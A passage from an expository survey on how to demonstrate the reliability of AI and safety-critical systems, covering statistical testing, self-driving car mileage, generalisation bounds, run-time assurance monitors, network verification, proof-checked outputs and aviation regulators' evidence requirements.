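Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the system would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n.

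For example, if the tissue classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen slides, its error rate is at most about 0.1%. One mistake would raise the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two would raise it to 6.3/n. To support a rate ten times lower, the hospital needs ten times as many slides. The rule also assumes that the slides represent those the classifier will see in use, and that nobody changes the classifier afterwards.

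### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical equipment in airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would shorten that to 340 years. The target is not excessive, because even at that failure rate, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board. The official target leaves out software faults, which they consider unreasonable.

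Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines two ways to shorten the test. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. For six experimental programs, the paper calculates that finding only the last bug that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

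The second way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In one experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that their system was hundreds of times safer than it is. Neural networks trained on similar images may well share difficult inputs too.

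These calculations assume that testing takes as long as use. Butler and Finelli point out that a system which handles one input a day could be tested in little more than a year if a computer could run ten tests a second. The tissue classifier could also be tested faster than it is used, since a computer can process slides much faster than patients arrive. But each test slide needs a reliable diagnosis, and supporting an error rate of one in a million would take 3 million slides. At five minutes per slide, a pathologist would need about 140 working years to diagnose them.

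Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that doubt then shifted to the simulator and the software that judges the results. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Because nobody could demonstrate the billion-hour target, some engineers had concluded that it was right to certify software without that demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini concluded instead that people should either accept a higher stated risk or not deploy the system.

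### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually have evidence about a system before they test it, from reviewing its design, proving some of its properties and using similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates these probabilities as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini show how much prior belief matters. With no earlier evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An assessor who wants to expect a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must almost believe in the million before testing begins. A good track record adds little. After ten successful projects with the same development method, an assessor who began with no opinion would still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve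 chance of falling short.

A complete prior also tends to include assumptions that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a few beliefs from the assessor, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is at least 100 times safer than that. The method places the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human rate, because a car with a much higher rate would probably have had a fatality during the test.

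An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs the odds to rise from 9:1 to 19:1 to be 95% confident. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while a car that is 100 times safer has a 99% chance. A clean record over that distance therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million miles without a fatality to reach 95%.

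The reduction in test miles comes from the prior, and someone who was already 95% confident would need no miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. They would also consider how many similar systems turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. This is reasonable, but such records are scarce. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents an assessor from adding hidden assumptions to the 90% prior confidence, but it cannot show that 90% was the right number.

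Poor records can also undermine the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. If the log shows only that the monitor made four mistakes, the assessor cannot tell whether the car braked for nothing or failed to brake for a person. The paper shows that even deliberately cautious use of such data can dangerously overstate the software's reliability.

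### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road vehicles are the best-studied case, because their failures are rare but not as rare as in aviation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to support three kinds of claim with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
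| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. For fatalities, dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test fails to detect the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate safety before selling the cars. They added that the human rate is also changing and was 1.73 in 1994.

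A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered almost exactly the distance in the first row. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (about 180 instead of about 1,020) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (three instead of 58). With only three events, chance could have had a large effect on the comparison of serious crashes. But the upper end of a 95% interval for the expected number of these crashes is about nine, so a reduction of at least 85% is well supported for these miles.

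The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

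Whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers is still uncertain. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over the same distance. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result and does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Even a fleet with a true fatality rate 80% below the human one would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test.

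### Which car, on which roads?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to safety arguments, holds that test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Waymo's mileage record combines many versions. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of its service so far, but the latest version may have driven only a small part of the total. To approve new software, Waymo relies on a separate safety case instead of the mileage. The safety case is a structured argument with evidence from simulations and other tests, and Waymo treats the crash record as a check on that process.

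How quickly crash records can reveal a bad update depends on the kind of crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, a software version would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to accumulate the 275 million miles needed to assess fatal crashes. Injury crashes are more frequent. Over five million miles, human drivers would have about 19, and Waymo's cars would normally have about three. An update that made the cars no better than human drivers would therefore probably show up within a week or two, though only after people had been hurt. All the cars may also run the same software, so one mistake could cause many crashes at once, which would violate the assumption that the trials are independent.

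Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a car's safety record carries over to a new version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough in their earlier example to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor is no longer assumed to be 90% confident that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

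Waymo adjusts its comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive. But the figures leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average is also a low standard in one respect, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

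Simulation can supply some of the rare events missing from the record. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test concentrates on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. However, all of these crashes involved human mistakes, so they would not include a situation that only the software handles badly.

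### Bounds from the training data

Machine-learning theory also offers generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's error on new cases (its true error) can exceed its measured error. If developers have kept a separate test set, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to give such a bound. With 10,000 test images, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence.

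The training images are harder to use, because the network may have memorised them. A PAC-Bayes bound allows for this by measuring how far training moved the network from its starting point. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a probability distribution P over possible weights. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the network draws its weights at random from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

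true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n]

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It is small if the network needed to learn little from the data and large if training had to adjust many weights precisely.

Suppose a network has a training error of 2% on 60,000 images, KL is 5,000 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm is about 9.2, so the fraction is 5,009.2 / 120,000, or 0.042. Its square root is 0.204, and the true error is at most 22.4%. If the network has a million weights and they add more than about 0.12 each to KL on average, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

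For a long time, error bounds for large networks were usually too loose to be useful. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained useful bounds for networks with many more weights than training images, but only for sorting handwritten digits into two groups. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later obtained useful bounds for large language models by compressing the models heavily. Those bounds limit the average error in predicting text, not the rate of false answers.

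*MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem et al., 2024) tested generalisation bounds on aviation tasks for the European aviation regulator. The tasks included transcribing air traffic control, finding damage in photographs of aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The report also found that networks that look worse on some measures of complexity do better on new data.

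For a finished product, a fresh test set is usually a better choice than a PAC-Bayes bound. In the example above, 10,000 extra images gave a margin of 1.2 points, while the bound gave 20 points. The bound is more useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, or when researchers want to understand why training works.

Both methods limit only the average error over cases drawn from the same population as the data, so, like marginal coverage, they give no guarantee for a single patient. Galibert and colleagues raise this concern about a model with 95% accuracy, whose safety depends on where the 5% of errors occur.

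### Random samples from a defined domain

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) argue that assessments of AI systems should centre on measured performance. They would require the developer to define the distribution of cases the system is intended for, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and test the final model on independent random samples from that distribution. They say that the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA had the only certification scheme then on the market that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process.

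The main advantage of testing is that it works for a model of any size and directly measures how often the answers are right, which is what users care about. It also exposes vague claims, because a vendor who advertises 99% accuracy has to state which patients, scanners and diseases the figure covers.

The usual objection is that random samples miss the worst cases. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that testing can reveal defects but never prove their absence, and that verification can prove it for traditional systems but not for AI. The claim about verification is too sweeping, since verifiers have proved properties of small networks such as those for aircraft collision avoidance. The claim about testing is true, but Nessler and colleagues propose to measure a failure rate, not to show that it is zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether a low average failure rate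 is enough.

Testing may not show that failures are rare enough when the disease itself is rare. Suppose one slide in 10,000 shows an unusual tumour that the tissue classifier always misses. A random sample of 3,000 slides has a 74% chance of containing no such tumour. If the classifier makes no other mistakes, it will probably pass the test, and the hospital can claim an error rate of at most 0.1%. That claim is true, because missing this tumour adds only 0.01% to the error rate, but it does not protect the patients who have the tumour.

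The second requirement partly solves the problem, because the hospital can set a separate standard for this tumour. If the classifier recognises it on all of 300 randomly chosen slides that show it, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%. But finding 300 such slides could mean searching through 3 million, and somebody must already know about the tumour. This approach also works poorly against attackers, because they can choose the inputs on which the system fails, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use.

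Changes in the population are also a problem for testing, as they are for conformal prediction. A written definition of the domain helps a hospital notice some of these changes. If the definition names the scanner, the hospital knows to test again when it gets a new one. For a car, the definition might list cities, road types and weather, but testers can only sample today's traffic. If a city introduces a new kind of road sign next year, the car may still be within its defined domain, even though no test drive included the sign.

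## Can a system be designed so that its safety or its answers can be proved?

When neither verification nor testing can show that a large network is reliable enough, engineers can design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on that network. A simple controller can override the large network, or a network small enough to verify can replace it. Developers can also restrict what a model can learn, or accept its answers only when they come with a proof.

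### Overriding a learned controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex design, which combines an unverified main controller with a verified backup and a verified monitor that switches control between them. The main controller can be a neural network of any size. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that levels the wings and pulls up.

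To show that such a system is safe, engineers have to prove an invariant, a property that stays true once it is true. Take a car driving towards a wall. "The car has not hit the wall" is too weak, because a car one metre away at 20 metres per second satisfies it and will still crash. The invariant must be that the car can still stop:

d ≥ v² / (2b)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the deceleration that the brakes can always provide. When the car brakes at b, each metre it travels reduces both sides by one metre, so the inequality holds until the car stops.

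If the monitor checks the car every Δt seconds, it must allow for the worst that the network can do between checks, which is to accelerate as hard as possible, at a. It therefore leaves the network in control only if

d ≥ vΔt + aΔt²/2 + (v + aΔt)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed reached by then. If this condition holds, the car will still be able to stop at the next check, whatever the network does. If the condition fails, the monitor brakes, which also preserves the invariant. With v = 20, a = 3, b = 5 and ten checks per second, the monitor takes over at 43.2 metres, only 3.2 metres before the last point at which braking would still stop the car in time.

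The proof assumes that the brakes work as stated. On a wet road where b is only 3, a car that starts braking at 43.2 metres hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. The monitor also needs the true distance to the wall. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the car's safety again depends on a large network.

There is no such simple formula for an aircraft, but the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position. The position is safe if the simulated flight stays within all limits and ends in a state that the backup can keep safe indefinitely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on a modified F-16. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, and its share of control grew as the aircraft approached a limit.

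In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its minimum and maximum altitudes and inside the permitted airspace. It exceeded the limit on g-forces by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The model also ignored wind and changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits to prevent this.

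The pilot in these tests was human, but the proof applies equally to commands from a network. In July 2026, an AI agent flew another modified F-16 (Smith 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). The safeguard there was a test pilot who could switch back to human control, a sensible precaution but not a proof.

A monitor can also make a system safe but less useful. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a network that steers a drone through mazes, with a safety layer that brakes when necessary. The drone avoided the walls, but in one set of mazes it reached the goal less often with the layer than without it. When the developers added the layer only after training, the drone could stop and remain stuck because the layer kept cancelling the same command.

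A backup controller that engineers can verify in advance can be hard to find. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace that verification, so even the backup can be a neural network.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, consider a monitor that has learned which states are safe. They use conformal prediction to decide when the monitor should take over, so the guarantee is statistical. A new switching rule also changes which states the system visits, which can violate the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes. They therefore calibrate a second time, on complete runs of the final system.

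### Verifying a network together with its machine

The network verifiers described earlier mostly check one output at a time. When a network steers a machine, each output affects the next input, so small errors can build up. A proof about the whole loop needs both the network's weights and equations that describe the machine.

One method computes reachable sets. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeats this for each step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for those steps.

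It is hard to keep the computed sets of reachable states small. Suppose a controller moves a machine at position x by −0.5x at each step, halving its distance from zero. If the machine starts between −1 and 1, it will be within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But interval propagation ignores the link between the position and the move, so it adds a range of ±0.5 to a range of ±1 and gets ±1.5 after one step. After ten steps its range is ±57.7, which is correct but too wide to be useful. Better tools use linear bounds or polynomials, and split the starting set when necessary.

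Reachable sets usually cover a limited time, but a Lyapunov function can prove that a system approaches its target however long that takes. The function gives each state a number V. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed share at every step. In the example, V = x² works because halving x reduces V by 75%.

A barrier function proves that a system never leaves a safe region. It gives each state a number h, which is negative outside the region. If h can never fall faster than α × h, for some positive constant α, it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. In the braking example, d − v²/(2b) is a barrier function while the car brakes, because braking at b keeps it constant.

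Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN can check these conditions even if V is a neural network. A Lyapunov function often works only where V is below some value ρ, but the verifier needs a box of states. It therefore proves that every state in the box either has a V of at least ρ or leads to a state in the box with a sufficiently lower V.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for a yearly comparison of tools that verify such loops. Four tools took part, and the table combines the results of the three that used the standard version of the problems:

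| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | Proved |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | Stay in bounds or reach a target | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle (simple car) | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | Avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | Proved in 3 cases, refuted in 5 |
| Single pendulum | Bring the angle into range and keep it there | Proved |
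| Double pendulum | Keep angles and speeds in range | Proved for one controller, refuted for the other |
| Airplane | Keep position and angles in range for 2 s | Refuted |
| Attitude control | Avoid unsafe rotation for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach and hold a height | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | Proved for both controllers |
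| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | Proved only from a smaller starting set |

None of these networks has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the results have hardly changed since 2025. The starting set for the CartPole proof was 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. The docking spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the computed sets became too large to prove it. Training a network to be robust can shorten the computation considerably. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary navigation network and 2.3 seconds for one trained this way.

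The VerticalCAS results depend on what the pilot does. In one case where the aircraft is initially descending, the system is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot chooses the worst one. Results also depend on how the networks' timing is modelled. The fourth tool, immrax, refuted the single-pendulum property that the other three had proved. The results do not conflict, because immrax analysed a different system, in which the networks respond continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

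A proof of this kind can cover very few situations. The cruise control proof applies to a car that starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second behind a car that brakes in one particular way. It also assumes that the network receives exact distances and speeds, and that the equations describe the real car.

### Building the property into the model

Developers can sometimes choose a type of model that cannot violate a required property. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, none of its operations can reverse the order of two inputs, so raising any input never lowers the output. For debt, which should lower the score, the bank can enter the negative of the amount. The proof covers every applicant and doesn't require a verifier.

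However, a ReLU network with only positive weights can't learn diminishing returns, because each extra pound of income adds at least as much to its output as the one before. An extra £10,000 probably matters more to someone who earns £20,000 than to someone who earns £200,000. In 1997, Joseph Sill proposed networks that take maximums and minimums of simple functions. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone relationship.

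Even these networks lose accuracy if the true relationship changes direction. Suppose the default rate is 6% among people who use none of their credit limit, 3% among those who use a little and 10% among those who use most of it. A model whose predicted risk must never fall as use increases cannot reproduce the drop from 6% to 3%. If the first two groups are equally large, its best option is to predict 4.5% for both, which is off by 1.5 percentage points for each group.

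Additive models are more restrictive. They compute a score by adding a separate function for each feature: f₁(income) + f₂(debt) and so on. If each of 20 features has ten bands, the model is a table of 200 numbers. Comparing neighbouring bands takes 180 checks, which are enough to prove that the score moves in the right direction for all 10²⁰ combinations of bands. The bank can also state exactly how many points each feature added to or took from an applicant's score.

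The drawback of an additive model is that the effect of one feature can't depend on another. If high debt is dangerous only for people with insecure jobs, the model must deduct the same number of points from everyone with high debt. The loss of accuracy is often small. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that an additive neural network's typical error in predicting credit scores was about 5% larger than that of an ordinary deep network. Developers can add functions for selected pairs of features, which recovers some of the accuracy but makes the model harder to check.

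None of this proves that people with low scores will default. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model for pneumonia in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals treated them more intensively. The model's simple form made the problem easy to see and correct, but did not prevent it. This design also doesn't suit the tissue classifier, because a single pixel's brightness provides almost no information about cancer.

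### Answers that come with proofs

Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust its author, just as they don't have to trust a verifier that produces a proof record. Lean's kernel, the small core of the proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. The AI in the calibration example solved nine of 87 conjectures, a failure rate of about 90% that would be unacceptable in a tissue classifier. If a model writes its proofs in Lean, the checker rejects the bad ones, so a failure wastes only computing time.

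OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates the advantage. Mathematicians can rely on the result without knowing how the model works or how often it is wrong. They still have to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the formal statement contradicts the hypothesis.

The same method works for software if someone can specify what a program should do. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated 1,007 programming problems, with their solutions and formal specifications, into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of the theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Earlier in 2026, the best model had proved only 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt, using a different proof system, Verus. The change of system probably explains little of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 also used Verus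 to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs.

When proofs are this easy to produce, the main risk is an error in translation. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every specification before translating it into Lean. Test cases confirmed 658 of the restated versions, and an AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sampling. In one group of 134, the agent checked 20 and found no errors, which by the rule of three is consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%. The team also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs matched the originals' every time.

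Specifications can also be missing or too weak. A program that should return the largest number in a list might have the specification "the result is at least 0". If the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, it satisfies this specification, and a checker will correctly accept a proof that it does, even though the right answer is 7.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how common such problems are. They used an existing method to generate programs with Claude Opus 4.7 and check them with Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement for the result. Dafny had still proved other things about them, such as that they eventually stop.

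Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. On two other sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though mistakes in the tests or in the conversion to another programming language could also contribute. A buyer of "verified" software should ask to see the specification as well as the proof.

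### Checking a chatbot against rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply a similar idea to a chatbot's answers. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes how such a system works. A language model turns a policy document into logical rules, then translates each question and answer into the same formal language. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, can then compare the answer with the rules.

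Suppose a shop gives refunds only for unopened items returned within 30 days. A customer says that she bought a kettle three weeks ago, and the chatbot promises a refund. An accurate translation records that 21 days have passed but doesn't specify whether the box is unopened. The solver then finds that the rules allow a refund but don't guarantee one. If the translation wrongly adds that the box is unopened, the solver approves the promise. Its deduction is valid, but the language model added a premise that the customer never stated.

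This mistake can be hard to notice. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four translations of a question about whether more people have some kind of connection to Genghis Khan or to Julius Caesar. All four include the assumption that Genghis Khan's number is larger, so the solver can confirm only that this assumption is consistent with the others, which include invented figures. Comparing translations helps when they disagree, but these four share the same error.

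Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, likewise warn that a solver's success doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. They train language models to write formal programs and correct them using a solver's feedback. A solver can detect a contradiction or a syntax error, but not a plausible premise that the customer never stated. Experts can review the formal version of a fixed set of company rules once. But the chatbot's answers are new each time, so translating them can still introduce errors, and the translation's reliability has to be measured by testing.

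A hospital could use such a checker to confirm that a prescribed dose is within the limit for the patient's weight, or that a pathology report doesn't call the same sample both benign and malignant. The tumour diagnosis itself has no such rules, so the hospital would need further evidence from the patient, such as another biopsy.

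## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators mostly accept test results, monitoring of the system in use, and records of how developers built and checked it. They rarely require mathematical proof of what a learned model will do. The table gives the operative words of five sets of rules and the main evidence companies need under each.

| Rules | Operative words | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
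| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), AI guidance | "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities" | Development records and tests, then monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Development records and declared accuracy |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" | Statistical results from patients |
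| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "careful and competent human drivers" | Approval tests, then monitoring |
| Bank of England, model-risk rules for banks | "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge" | Independent review and monitoring |

These phrases allow a proof but don't require one. Aviation regulators have done the most to work out where a proof could count as evidence.

### Why aviation is starting with minor functions

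Aviation regulators already accept proofs about conventional software. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace code to written requirements and test it thoroughly. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some of the tests with formal proofs. In 2003, a program called Astrée proved that the 132,000 lines of code in the Airbus A340's main flight-control software could not cause errors such as division by zero.

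Neural networks do not fit these rules. Engineers normally judge a set of tests partly by how much of the code it exercises. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, explain that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network because every unit takes part in almost every calculation. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a written requirement, either.

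Aviation software is graded by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and at lower levels it will accept only models trained on labelled examples before installation.

This restriction makes statistical evidence much more practical. A major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting the target for major failures takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 test units could complete in about four months. These targets do not formally apply to software faults, but they show how much easier it is to gather convincing evidence at level C than at level A.

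### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as a response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. The rules cover AI that assists or cooperates with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

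In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its Concept Paper, the guidance on which it bases its expectations. The draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Comments closed on 12 August. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA meanwhile sets special conditions for individual products, based on the Concept Paper.

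The central idea is learning assurance, which means the developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. This includes documenting the data, measuring performance on independent test data, and checking that the installed model behaves like the trained one. If the hardware changes, the developer must do a new analysis, which should catch some of the rounding problems described earlier. One objective requires quantifiable generalisation bounds.

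In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) recommended evidence in proportion to a system's effect on safety. It suggested that authorities ask whether tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the operator will notice if performance gets worse, and how the developer verified the model's robustness. The developer could answer the last question with either a proof or tests.

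### What EASA's studies found about proofs

The ForMuLA study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, published in April 2023, matched formal methods to EASA's certification objectives. It found that proofs could help show that a model is stable under ordinary small changes, robust to unusual inputs and consistent with its intended behaviour. The test case was a Collins network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground, so its mistakes do not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

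EASA says that the project identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with its objectives. A proof can therefore support an application, but this finding does not oblige applicants to provide one. The study recommended no particular tools and concluded that such tools need further development to handle larger networks.

In May 2022, before the ForMuLA study came out, EASA launched a broader two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA asked for guarantees on generalisation, on the completeness and representativeness of data, and on robustness. The final report gives the contractors' opinion and does not bind EASA.

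The results for data were the least encouraging. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them, and experts still had to interpret the results. This is a serious gap because most statistical guarantees depend mainly on the data being representative, and that is left to expert judgement.

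Galibert and colleagues found their generalisation bounds inconclusive for deep networks, and they recommend adding other evidence, including statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction. This is the clearest mention of conformal prediction in EASA's published work on approval, but it comes from contractors, who suggest it as supplementary evidence.

On robustness, they compare three approaches:

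| Question | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trained model stable? | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Is it biased? | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Which states can the system reach? | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Does the method work at scale? | Needs people | Yes, by sampling | Yes, but only locally |

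They recommend combining the approaches. According to the table, formal methods are poorly suited to questions about bias and usually cover only small neighbourhoods of inputs, so a general demand for proof would be hard to meet.

### A generalisation bound without probability

Collins has found a way to prove a generalisation bound deductively for small networks. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes the method, which is to divide all possible inputs into regions and prove a limit on the network's error in each.

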